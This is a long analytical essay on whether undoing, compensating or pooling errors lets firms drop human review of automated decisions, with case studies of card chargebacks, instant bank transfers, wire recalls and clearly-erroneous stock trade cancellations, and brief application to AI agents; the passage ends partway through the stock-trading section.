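# Reversibility, Chargebacks and Insurance as Preconditions for Removing Human Review

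## Undoing, compensating and pooling errors, and why they might replace human review

Human review of a decision means a person checks and approves it before it takes effect. Under full automation, decisions take effect without that check, although people may still design the system, sample its output or audit it later. Much of economic life already runs this way, with software approving card payments, matching buyers and sellers of shares, settling insurance claims and buying advertising space. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to act through tools, now edit software, send email, make contracts and spend money, sometimes with a person approving each step and sometimes without.

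One explanation is that human review disappeared because errors could be reversed or compensated afterwards, or the losses shared. If a bank can reverse a wrong payment, or someone pays the person it harmed, or many customers share the loss through fees and premiums, then checking every decision in advance may cost more than it saves. For AI agents, this explanation suggests building ways to repair errors before removing human reviewers. But review may instead have disappeared because the errors were trivial, because there were too many decisions to check, or because somebody else paid for the mistakes.

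### What would count as evidence

Stated loosely, the explanation fits almost any history. It becomes testable as separate claims about timing, necessity and sufficiency.

If repair made it possible to remove human review, the repair mechanism must have existed first. Refund rules that arrived only after people complained were a response to automation. For AI agents, the public record gives little support for the claim that repair came first. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They could clearly see how the agent used its tools in 40 documents, how someone monitored it in 37, a way to recover from errors in 2, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in 1. These counts measure what developers disclose, so some systems probably have recovery tools that nobody has described.

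The claim that these mechanisms are necessary means that full automation did not last without a way to undo, compensate for or pool errors. The claim concerns lasting automation because a firm can drop human review for a year or two before losses, a court or a regulator bring it back. A fully automated system that ran for many years with none of the three mechanisms would refute the claim.

Sufficiency means that having a way to undo, compensate or pool errors was enough to replace human review. A field where people can easily reverse errors but still check every decision beforehand would count against it. So would an automated system that collapsed even though its operator could repair the damage.

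### Three kinds of repair

Undoing an action means restoring the state that existed before it. For example, a writer can undo the deletion of a chapter from a private document by restoring it from the version history. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which classifies AI agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them, sets three requirements for exact undo. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever acted must already have the power to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Deleting a public post that people have already read therefore does not exactly undo it.

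Compensation leaves the action in place and gives money or credit to the person it harmed. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* gives an example from the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A customer disputes a transaction and the bank cannot produce its records in order, so it credits her account and takes the loss without recovering the original payment. It writes to tell her that it considers the matter closed.

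Pooling spreads losses over many people or transactions. Thousands of households pay fire insurance premiums, and the few whose houses burn are compensated from that money. Insurance doesn't undo the fires or reduce the total loss, but it keeps any one household from ruin. This depends on fires breaking out in different houses at different times, so pooling can fail when a shared cause produces errors for many users at once.

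Undoing an error reduces the loss, while compensation and pooling only change who bears it. That difference affects whether each gives anyone a reason to stop reviewing.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule puts the pieces together. Review pays when

c < p × q × b × [(1 − r) × L + d]

c is the cost of one review, p the chance that the decision is wrong, and q the share of errors that a reviewer catches. L is the loss from an error, r the share of that loss that someone recovers afterwards, and d the cost of recovering it. b is the share of the remaining cost that falls on whoever decides whether to have review.

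The term in brackets is the final cost of an error, which is the unrecovered loss plus the cost of recovering the rest. The formula includes p × q because a review prevents that cost only if there is an error and the reviewer notices it. It includes b because the decider counts only its own share of the cost.

American negligence law has long used a cruder version of this rule. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* sets out Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant breaches the duty of care by omitting a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of injury times its size. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, offers a closer match. It proves that reviewing an item is worthwhile exactly when its chance of being correct is below 1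 − r_H − c/L, where r_H is the chance that the item is still wrong after review. Since review lowers the chance of error from p to r_H, a drop of p × q, this condition is the same as c < p × q × L. The longer rule also accounts for recovery and who pays. Neither version works well when reviewers differ in skill or introduce errors of their own.

Suppose a decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a reviewer catches half of all errors, each review costs $20, and the decider bears the whole loss (b = 1). Suppose also that undoing the decision, where possible, recovers 90% of the loss and costs $500.

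| Loss from one error | Review saves, on average, without undo | Review saves, on average, with undo | Is a $20 review worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0.04 | $0.04 | Never |
| $50,000 | $25 | $2.75 | Only without undo |
| $1,000,000 | $500 | $50.25 | Either way |

(In the $80 row undo makes no difference, because nobody would spend $500 to recover $72.)

So undo changes whether review is worthwhile only for mid-sized losses. With these numbers, review is worth its cost from a loss of $40,000 without undo, and from $395,000 with it. Above $395,000, the tenth of the loss that undo can't recover is enough to justify a reviewer. The range depends on the error rate, and at 1 error in 100 it runs from $4,000 to $35,000.

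Small and very large decisions are a problem for the strict claim that a repair mechanism is both necessary and sufficient for removing human review. Small decisions should stay automated even when there is no way to repair errors, so repair isn't necessary. Very large ones should keep their reviewers even where undo works well, so it isn't sufficient either. Decisions between these extremes are more informative about when repair can replace review.

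When the decider compensates the victim with its own money, r doesn't change, because nothing has been recovered. But b rises towards 1, which makes review more attractive to the decider. A refund policy can still help to remove review, because customers who expect a refund have less reason to insist on a check. If a third party pays the refund, b stays low, so the decider has little reason to review either.

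Pooling does not appear in the formula because it leaves the average loss unchanged. It removes the need for extra caution by those who could not survive a large loss. A small firm facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million might sensibly spend more on checking than the $500 in the table, but an insured firm need not. Pooling can also lower b if the premium does not rise with the firm's own record of errors.

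The rule treats decisions as separate, but their errors are often connected. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write the average cost of an AI agent's action as c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa). Here c is the cost of reviewing an action, a is the share of actions that go unreviewed, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the average cost is lowest with full review when h exceeds c, and with no review otherwise. If errors spread, some review can lower the average cost even when h is below c. For example, when β is 1.5 and h is four-fifths of c, the average cost is lowest when only about 8% of actions go unreviewed. These figures are illustrative, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has yet estimated the parameters from a real deployment.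 In their model, being able to undo actions lowers h but does not slow the spread of an error that nobody has noticed.

### The value of waiting

Economists reached the central idea in the 1970s, while thinking about forests and wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices with uncertain consequences that the chooser may learn more about later. In such cases waiting has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, and they call the resulting pull towards delay the irreversibility effect. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry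 proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

In an invented example, a road is worth $100 million if construction starts now and $90 million if it starts next year. The forest in its path will turn out to be worth either nothing or $180 million, with even odds, and the planners will know which by next year. If the road can't be undone, building now gains $10 million on average. Waiting gains $45 million on average, because the planners build the $90 million road only if the forest proves worthless. If they could remove the road after a year and restore the forest at no cost, building now would gain more than waiting. It would average $55 million, because the road would bring $100 million if the forest proved worthless and $10 million from one year's use if it didn't.

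Human review is a short wait of this kind, in which a person may learn something before the decision takes effect. If the decision can be undone, the reviewer can learn afterwards instead, so the wait loses most of its value. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who learns nothing by looking (q = 0) adds only delay, even if the action is permanent.

The effect has exceptions, mostly in choices of degree, such as how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another. The 1974 results apply directly to approving or refusing a single decision, because that choice is all-or-nothing.

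### Who should pay for an error

Waiting and undoing concern the size of a loss. Lawyers who write about who should bear a payment loss often start from a 1987 article by Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin, *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments*. Facciolo, in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*, names their three principles. Under loss spreading, the loss should fall on the party that can best divide it among many people. Under loss reduction, it should fall on the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Loss imposition concerns the expense of settling who pays, and favours plain rules over arguments about fault. Cooter and Rubin concluded that a bank should pay, whether or not it was careless, when it alone can reduce the loss. When customers can also take precautions, they should bear part of the loss, up to a fairly low limit.

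In the review rule, loss spreading is pooling, loss reduction puts b close to 1 for whoever controls the system, and loss imposition keeps d small. A bank in that position bears nearly the whole cost of its own errors, so the choice of where to keep reviewers that is best for the bank is close to the one that is best for everybody. According to Mann, in *Making Sense of Payments Policy in the Information Age*, US law already works roughly like this for most high-technology payments. It assigns almost all losses from unauthorised transactions to the system's operator, on the unstated assumption that only the operator can improve the technology.

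It is hard to identify the party best placed to prevent a loss. Gillette and Walt, in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, note that banks know more about current frauds, while customers are better placed to take some of the precautions against them. A right to have a loss repaired can also be worthless in practice. Rubin, in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* (1997), argued that the cost of litigation often keeps consumers from suing and that merchants outspend those who do. Where using a remedy costs more than it returns, r is zero whatever the statute provides. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive.

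### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for the absence of human review is that the stakes are small. Gillette and Walt cite a survey in which US banks reported one loss claim for every 29,923 debit card transactions in 2003, with an average loss per fraud case of $294 for cards used with a signature and $371 for cards used with a PIN. That is about one cent per transaction. Nobody can check a payment for one cent, so small losses explain the absence of human review without a chargeback rule, which gives a right to have the card issuer reverse the payment. Cheques were larger, averaging $1,065 against $40 for debit card payments. On their rough estimate of one fraud case per 4,880 cheques, at about $1,098 each, fraud cost some 22 cents per cheque, still far less than a clerk's time. These figures somewhat overstate the case for this explanation, because card operators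 had already invested heavily in fraud prevention and the one cent is the loss that remained after automated checks.

Volume is another candidate, and it acts through c and q. When reviewers are scarce, each review delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this with a congestion cost θ for each unit of reviewer time, a loss K if an error escapes, and a rate κ at which extra time finds errors. Total cost is lowest when reviewers spend time only on items whose chance of error exceeds θ/(κK). As the queue grows, θ rises and more items fall below this cut-off. In the worked example, a queue that triples the real cost of a review from $20 to $60 raises the loss at which review pays from $40,000 to $120,000, with no undo involved.

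Reviewers also become less careful when they have too much to review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts click "approve" by reflex. If that cuts the share of errors caught from one half to one tenth, the $40,000 line rises to $200,000. The paper proposes blocking some actions by rule, allowing others by rule and sending only the rest to a person, depending on how reversible the actions are and how much damage they could do. Reversibility therefore helps determine which reviews to drop when there are too many.

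The least comfortable explanation is that b is near zero, so the losses fall on people with no say over review. Under the Hand formula in negligence law, a firm breaches no duty by skipping a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent, and the injured party bears the harm. Firms that cannot pay for the damage they cause also have too little reason to avoid it, which *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) covers as the judgment-proof problem. Bargaining power also affects who bears losses. Levitin (2011) argues in *Private Disordering* that payment card fraud losses often fall on the party least able to leave the system, even if it can do little to prevent fraud. The automated debt notices that governments sent in Australia and Michigan are stronger evidence of losses falling on others.

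A low b is also easy to mistake for a working repair mechanism. In the worked example, with b at 0.1 and no undo, review becomes worthwhile only at a loss of $400,000, close to the $395,000 threshold with 90% recovery and b = 1. An observer who knew only that a firm had stopped reviewing $50,000 decisions could not tell whether it could reverse its mistakes or had passed the losses on to someone else.

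A list of automated industries is not enough to show which explanation is right. If review disappeared because stakes were small, reviewers should still check the large transactions within the same system. If it disappeared because of volume, it should have gone when the number of decisions jumped, whether or not anyone could reverse them. If it disappeared because losses fell on others, it should be thinnest where victims find it hardest to complain. Testing the repair explanation requires two systems that handle similar sums at similar volumes, one with reversible transactions and one without. The explanation predicts that people kept checking in the second. Card payments and instant bank transfers are close to such a pair.

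## Card payments and instant bank transfers, with and without chargebacks

A card purchase and an instant bank transfer look much alike to the person paying. Software approves either one within seconds, almost always without a bank employee seeing it. If something goes wrong, a cardholder can ask her bank to pull the money back from the shop, whereas someone who sent an instant transfer usually has to rely on the recipient to return it.

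### One disputed purchase

Suppose a thief uses the debit card number of a woman in the United States to buy a $200 coat from a shop's website, and she finds the charge on her bank statement. Her bank is the issuer, and the bank that collects the shop's card payments is the acquirer. Visa's rulebook (Visa, 2024) sets out what each bank must do and by when.

After she reports the coat, the issuer must put $200 back in her account within five business days unless it decides that the case needs more investigation. This credit is provisional, so the issuer can still take it back.

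The issuer then files the dispute under a reason code, a number that classifies the complaint. Visa's guide for merchants (2023) groups the codes into fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes. The coat dispute falls under 10.4, fraud in which nobody presented the physical card. If she had ordered the coat herself and never received it, the code would be 13.1. The code determines the deadline, what evidence counts and which side holds the money during the dispute.

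The chargeback takes $200 from the acquirer, which deducts it from the merchant's account. By then the merchant has usually shipped the coat, so it loses both the coat and the $200. If the merchant has gone out of business and its account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss.

To get its money back after a chargeback, a merchant has to send evidence. For an online order, it can show that the buyer's billing address matched the bank's records, that it shipped to that address and that somebody signed for the parcel. A merchant can also protect itself beforehand with Visa Secure, which authenticates the buyer at checkout. If fraud still gets through, the issuer, rather than the merchant, generally bears the loss.

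When the merchant's evidence is strong, the issuer must normally go back to the cardholder and then explain to the acquirer why she still disputes the charge. If the issuer concedes, it returns the $200 to the acquirer. It can charge her again only if its own investigation finds that she authorised the purchase. Even then, it must honour her cheques and preauthorised payments for five business days without overdraft fees, according to *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. If the issuer refuses to concede, the acquirer can ask Visa to arbitrate. The losing bank then owes the disputed sum and Visa's fees, which can exceed that sum.

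| Stage | Time allowed | Who is $200 short |
|---|---|---|
| The charge appears | | Cardholder |
| Issuer gives provisional credit | 5 business days from her report | Issuer |
| Issuer files the dispute | 120 days from the transaction | Merchant, or acquirer if the merchant cannot pay |
| Acquirer sends the merchant's evidence | 30 days | Merchant |
| Issuer accepts or rejects the evidence | 30 days | Issuer or cardholder if it accepts, merchant if it rejects |
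| Acquirer asks for arbitration | 10 days | Merchant until Visa rules, then the loser |

A bank that misses one of the deadlines after filing loses automatically.

A dispute over a coat that never arrived follows a different route from a fraud claim. *Visa chargebacks*, a guide by the payment processor Adyen, calls the fraud route "Allocation" and the route for consumer disputes and processing errors "Collaboration". Under Collaboration, the acquirer's reply returns the money to the merchant's side, and the issuer must then decide whether to continue the dispute. Under Allocation, the merchant has to continue the dispute to recover its money. After the issuer files, a case can take 70 days to reach arbitration under Allocation and 100 under Collaboration.

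Patrick McKenzie writes in *Finality does not exist in payments* that an entry-level employee at the issuer makes almost all the decisions that matter in a credit card dispute. Banks decide similar cases differently, and those with wealthy customers side with the customer more often. McKenzie thinks these banks would automatically rule for the customer if card network rules allowed it.

Disputes are rare enough for people to handle. Visa (2026) reports that it processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Chargeflow, a company that sells chargeback software, cites Visa's earnings release for a total of 281.3 billion transactions in the year to September 2026. The periods do not quite match, but the figures imply roughly four disputes for every 10,000 payments. Reviewing the four that cardholders dispute takes much less work than checking all 10,000 beforehand.

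Software is now also taking over parts of dispute handling. Visa (2017) introduced a process that uses existing transaction data to block invalid disputes before they start. Merchants can set conditions for automatic refunds. In 2026 Visa announced AI tools that estimate merchants' chances of winning, draft their replies and summarise documents for the issuer's staff.

### The law behind the refund

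Visa's rules bind banks. A cardholder's own rights in the United States come from federal statutes, and they differ between credit and debit cards.

The U.S. Code limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and to nothing for use after she notifies the issuer. If the issuer sues her, it must prove either that she authorised the charge or that it met every condition for holding her liable. *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, from America's Credit Unions, notes that she has no deadline for reporting unauthorised use.

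The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 added a procedure for billing errors, including charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The customer has 60 days to complain in writing, and the lender must then promptly acknowledge the complaint and investigate. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, notes that the lender may not damage the customer's credit standing during the investigation. The customer can also withhold the disputed amount until it ends, so the lender has to wait for its money.

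With a debit card the money has already left her account, so the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, require the bank to investigate within 10 business days, or to give provisional credit if it wants longer. *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes three tiers of liability, which depend on how quickly she acts. She owes at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report the theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, her liability is unlimited for later losses that a timely report would have prevented.

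A bank can't charge her anything unless it has told her about these rules and how to report a problem, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Card network rules can't reduce her rights either. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* mention network rules that count the 60 days from the transaction, although the law counts them from the statement, and others that let a bank send her to the merchant before it investigates.

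### Which came first for cards

The repair explanation needs these protections to be older than automatic approval. For credit cards they are, though only just.

In the 1960s, shop assistants compared signatures. If a purchase exceeded a set amount, called the floor limit, they also telephoned an authorization centre, where a clerk looked up the account. Below the limit, the only check on the account was a printed list of bad card numbers. National BankAmericard, which later became Visa, switched on its computer network for authorizations in 1973. During the 1980s, shops adopted cheap terminals that dialled in automatically, and from 1992 banks used neural networks to score payments for fraud. Until April 2024, a Visa issuer could still charge back a purchase below the floor limit if the merchant had skipped authorization and the card was on the printed list.

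Congress passed the $50 cap in October 1970, and it took effect 90 days later, two years before the BankAmericard network. The billing-error rules took effect on 28 October 1975, according to the New York Fed's notice to banks in its district, *Proposed Fair Credit Billing Amendments* (1975). Very few shops had terminals then. Cardholders had both protections for years before software approved most purchases.

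That order fits the repair explanation but doesn't prove it. Congress was responding to complaints about banks mailing credit cards to people who had not asked for them, which the same 1970 law banned, rather than clearing the way for computers. Floor limits also weaken the explanation. Before Congress capped anyone's liability, shops were already letting small purchases through without a phone call because the call cost more than it was likely to save.

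Cash machines came into use in the United States before federal law limited customers' losses from theft. Chemical Bank installed one in New York State in 1969, and Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act nine years later. In the years between, Americans could withdraw cash without a teller, but no federal limit applied to what they could lose to a thief.

### Who bears the losses

The best public figures on fraud losses are for debit cards, because the Federal Reserve surveys the issuers. Its *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, which takes its fraud data from issuers with more than $10 billion in assets, reports that fraud cost all parties 17.6 basis points of transaction value in 2023, or $17.63 for every $10,000 spent. Merchants absorbed 49.9% of the losses, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. In 2011, total losses were 7.8 basis points, and issuers absorbed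 59.8%, merchants 38.3% and cardholders less than 1.8%.

Multiplying each share by the total shows how much each party lost per dollar spent.

| Fraud loss, in basis points of transaction value | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Merchants | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Cardholders | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| All parties | 7.8 | 17.6 |

Card issuers, whose software approves or declines each payment, lost about as much per dollar in 2023 as in 2011. Merchants and cardholders bore nearly all of the increase in losses. The issuers' share of an error's cost, b in the review rule, fell from about 0.6 to under 0.3.

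Online shopping explains much of the merchants' share of fraud losses. Purchases without a physical card grew from 9.6% of debit transactions in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023, and merchants bear 65.1% of the fraud losses on them. That percentage has fallen slightly since 2011, so merchants are paying more mainly because more of their sales are online. As the review rule predicts, online shops, which have the most to lose, commonly hold suspicious orders until an employee has checked them.

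The rise in cardholders' share of losses is harder to explain. It occurred for every type of fraud and every category of card, and was largest for prepaid cards, where cardholders now bear 56.3% of losses, and for counterfeit cards. Prepaid cards also have by far the highest fraud rate, at 312.6 basis points. US rules let issuers withhold the usual liability limits from prepaid customers whose identity they have not verified, which may partly explain why those customers bear so much of the loss. In February 2026 Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that cardholders' loss rates were rising both in shops and online, on every type of network. Hayashi suggests that knowing which consumers suffer these losses may help explain the trend, since financially vulnerable people are more likely to lose money to fraud.

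So the statutory caps do not keep cardholders' losses near zero in practice. Mann describes American law as placing almost all losses from unauthorised transactions on the system's operator. That description fitted debit cards much better in 2011 than in 2023. Levitin's argument about bargaining power would predict some of this shift, though Levitin also defends the federal caps as the main check on it. Levitin also notes that near-identical card systems have different liability rules and security standards in different countries, which suggests that at least some countries have chosen badly.

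Checking ordinary purchases by hand is still not worthwhile. The average US debit purchase in 2023 was about $46, so fraud cost roughly eight cents per purchase. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, about 0.12% of debit transactions were fraudulent. If checking a payment by phone costs $2 and catches half of all frauds, then without any chargeback, and with b at 1, the call is worth making only for purchases above about $3,300. If software first picks out payments with a 10% chance of fraud, the threshold falls to $40. Banks do roughly this when they text a cardholder to confirm an odd purchase. So chargebacks matter less for everyday amounts than for the rare large purchase and for the customer's willingness to use a card at all.

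McKenzie makes a strong case for that last effect. In the late 1990s it was unclear whether people would type card numbers into strangers' websites. In McKenzie's account, the guarantee of getting their money back did much to persuade them. On this view, chargebacks allowed online payments to reach a volume that made human review impossible.

### Cash machines in two countries

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the British security engineer Ross Anderson compared disputes over "phantom" cash withdrawals under opposite liability rules for the same machine. Customers swore they had never made these withdrawals.

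In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In *Judd v. Citibank* in 1980, a New York court believed Dorothy Judd's testimony over the bank's computer printouts. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof lay on the customer, who had no access to the bank's records and almost no way of meeting it. British banks told complainants that their systems could not be wrong. One complainant, a police constable called John Munden, was convicted of attempted fraud in 1994 after disputing withdrawals from his account. An appeal court cleared him in 1996, after his building society refused to let the defence's expert examine its computers.

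Anderson found that British banks grew careless and then suffered a wave of fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money on measures that worked. Each disputed withdrawal cost an American bank money, so it had a reason to find out what had happened, and putting cameras over the cash machines was cheaper than arguing with customers.

A comparison of a few countries can't rule out the effect of other differences between them, and banks that blame their customers also record less fraud, so the British figures are hard to interpret. Newer card data also suggest that generous consumer protection isn't enough to discipline banks. The Kansas City Fed puts fraud on debit cards used in person at 14.2 basis points on American networks such as Visa and Mastercard, compared with in-person rates for credit and debit cards together of 1.0 in Australia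 and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. If consumer protection were enough, the United States should have the lowest rates.

Who bears the loss matters more than whether the customer avoids it. American law moved losses away from the customer, but the card networks' rules shifted many of them to merchants, who don't design cards or decide which ones to approve. Europe required chips and PINs earlier than the United States did, and later made banks identify online buyers by two separate means. An American bank in Anderson's comparison ran the cash machine, held the records and paid for the errors, whereas different companies do those three things in a modern card network.

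Britain has since reversed its rule. Under 2009 regulations, the bank must prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and use of the correct card and PIN is not necessarily proof.

### Transfers that nobody can recall

Instant transfers carry money between bank accounts in seconds, at any hour. Britain's Faster Payments began in 2008. In the United States, the banks' own RTP network opened in 2017 and the Federal Reserve's FedNow in 2023. All three treat a completed payment as final. A sending bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank can refuse, and the recipient has often already moved it.

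When a customer did not make a bank transfer, British and American law requires a refund much as it does with cards. The gap in protection concerns people whom a criminal persuades to send the money themselves. The payer chooses the recipient and checks the amount, so in a sense a human reviews each payment, but this review doesn't catch the fraud because the criminal has deceived the payer. For more than a decade, British banks held that they owed nothing to customers who had approved a payment.

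The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint to the regulator in 2016. Several large banks signed a voluntary refund code in 2019 but applied it unevenly. Britain did not make refunds compulsory until 7 October 2024, more than 16 years after Faster Payments began.

The Payment Systems Regulator's scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities that a fraudster has tricked into sending a domestic transfer. The victim must claim within 13 months. The bank must normally pay within five business days, though it can pause that period to gather information, and it may deduct an excess of up to £100. The maximum refund is £85,000. The regulator first planned a limit of £415,000, but estimated that the lower one still covers more than 99% of cases. A bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it can't apply the negligence exception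 or the excess to a vulnerable person.

The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This was a larger change for the receiving bank, which opened the account the criminal used and previously had little to lose from doing so. In Cooter and Rubin's terms, the rule puts part of the loss on the only party able to close that account.

According to the regulator, banks returned 86% of the eligible money, about £27 million, in the scheme's first three months. The industry body UK Finance, whose wider count includes payments outside the scheme, reported that victims had recovered 62% of their losses in 2023. Total losses to these scams fell only slightly, from £460 million in 2023 to £451 million in 2024, although the number of cases fell by about a fifth. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier. The scheme compensates victims well, but the early figures don't show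 that it prevents fraud.

Banks gained a reason to check payments more carefully when they became liable in October 2024, and the government gave them more time to do it. Since 30 October 2024, a British bank that reasonably suspects fraud has been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while it makes enquiries. This brings human review of suspicious payments back to a system whose main selling point was speed, as the review rule predicts when b rises.

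The American argument over Zelle is about the same gap. Zelle launched in 2017 and is owned by a group of large banks through Early Warning Services. Under Regulation E, a bank must refund a transfer that a thief makes with a stolen password, but it generally owes nothing if the thief talks the customer into making the transfer herself. McKenzie's complaint is about stolen passwords. Some American institutions still believe that Zelle transfers are final even in that case, because Zelle's own rules don't provide for reversal. A private network's rules cannot override federal law.

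In 2023 Zelle began requiring its banks to refund victims of some scams in which criminals pose as a bank, a company or a government agency. In December 2024 the CFPB sued Early Warning Services, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. It alleged that the three banks' customers had lost more than $870 million over Zelle's seven years, and that the banks had failed to investigate complaints properly. The agency dropped the case in March 2025, after a change of administration. New York's attorney general sued Early Warning Services in August 2025, alleging that scammers had taken more than $1 billion through Zelle between 2017 and 2023. Some victims' protection therefore depends on a private network's policy.

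The European Union began with prevention. Since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers in euros and to check, before the customer confirms, whether the recipient's name matches the account number. A bank that fails to do this check is liable if the payment goes astray as a result. The European Commission proposed a broader Payment Services Regulation in 2023, and Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional deal on 27 November 2025. Under the deal a bank must refund a customer deceived by a criminal posing as that bank. This is narrower than the British scheme, which covers most kinds of deception. Online platforms must repay banks for some refunds if they knew about fraudulent content and left it up. Parliament and the Council still had to adopt the text formally, and banks get a transition period before it applies to them.

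In all three places, automation came first and compensation for tricked payers came later. The previous section's comparison with cards also goes against the repair explanation, because people did not keep checking payments in the system that lacked chargebacks. Faster Payments raised its limit from £10,000 at launch to £1 million in 2022, though most banks allow individual customers far less. Banks could tolerate full automation because customers who were tricked usually bore the loss themselves.

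### Finality by degrees, and the wires that people still check

McKenzie argues that even an "irrevocable" payment is final only with some probability, which depends on the payment system, the facts, the relationship between the parties and the law. On this view, a wire transfer is more final than a card payment, but no payment is completely final. In 2022, for example, the US government recovered much of the money from a $70 million Bitcoin transfer made in 2016. Payment systems publish rules that let both sides know roughly how likely a reversal is and that settle most disputes without a court.

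Banks use wires for house purchases and large business payments. If a bank sends one to the wrong account, someone in its operations department calls a counterpart at the receiving bank, and they often agree within minutes to send the money back. The sending bank then signs a short "hold harmless" letter, promising to cover the receiving bank's losses if a court later finds the reversal improper. McKenzie guesses that a few days of such calls reverse as much money as the roughly $4.5 billion in stolen Bitcoin that federal agencies took more than five years to recover.

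The arrangement relies on trust between institutions that expect to deal with each other again. It is less reliable across borders, and it offers little to someone who has wired money to a criminal, because the account may already be empty.

McKenzie also observes that wires are, on average, large enough to justify having a human in the loop, while most payments are not. Humans still review wires even though there is a decent method of undoing honest mistakes, which counts against the claim that being able to undo errors is sufficient to remove review. The review rule predicts this for very large sums.

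Reviewers do not always catch errors. In August 2020 Citibank, acting for the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay Revlon's lenders about $8 million in interest and instead wired them nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment, and all of them misunderstood the same settings in the software. Citibank asked for the money back the next day. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and in 2021 a federal judge ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. The reviewers' chance of catching the error, q, was zero despite three checks, and the informal recall did not recover the rest because Revlon already owed those lenders the money and they doubted that it would ever pay.

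Among these payment systems, the size of a payment predicts human review better than how easily it can be reversed. Card purchases are small and easy to reverse, and nobody checks them. Ordinary instant transfers are also small but very hard to reverse, and for years hardly anyone checked them either. Large wires are harder to reverse than card purchases but easier than instant transfers, and people do check them. Reversibility had more influence on who lost money when the software was wrong than on whether people checked payments. In Britain, some of the checking returned only after a rule about who bears those losses.

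## Stock trading and the cancellation of erroneous trades

A cardholder's bank has 120 days to dispute a payment, but a broker whose software buys shares on a US exchange at an absurd price has 30 minutes to ask the exchange to cancel the trade. Since 2022, exchanges have usually refused if the trade was made during normal trading hours. Exchanges had a way to undo errors while software was taking over stock trading, but they have since given up most of it.

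### How an exchange cancels a trade

US exchanges call such a trade "clearly erroneous" and have nearly identical rules on it. Only a member of the exchange, normally a brokerage firm, can ask for a review, so an investor who mistyped an order has to go through a broker. Under Nasdaq's rule, the request must give the time, stock, number of shares, price, whether it was a buy or a sell, and the reason for thinking it an error. Nasdaq then notifies the other party, generally within 30 minutes. An official can accept a request up to an hour after the trade if the price was wildly wrong. The losing side can appeal. *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023), the request form of another exchange, MIAX, allows 30 minutes after the ruling to do so.

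Officials decide whether to cancel a disputed trade mainly by comparing its price with a reference price, normally the last sale before it. They cancel only if the gap reaches a set percentage. *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022), a Nasdaq filing published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the thresholds for normal hours. The *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy* of CODA Markets, a smaller trading venue, doubles them for the early and late sessions, when fewer people trade.

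| Reference price | Normal hours | Early and late sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

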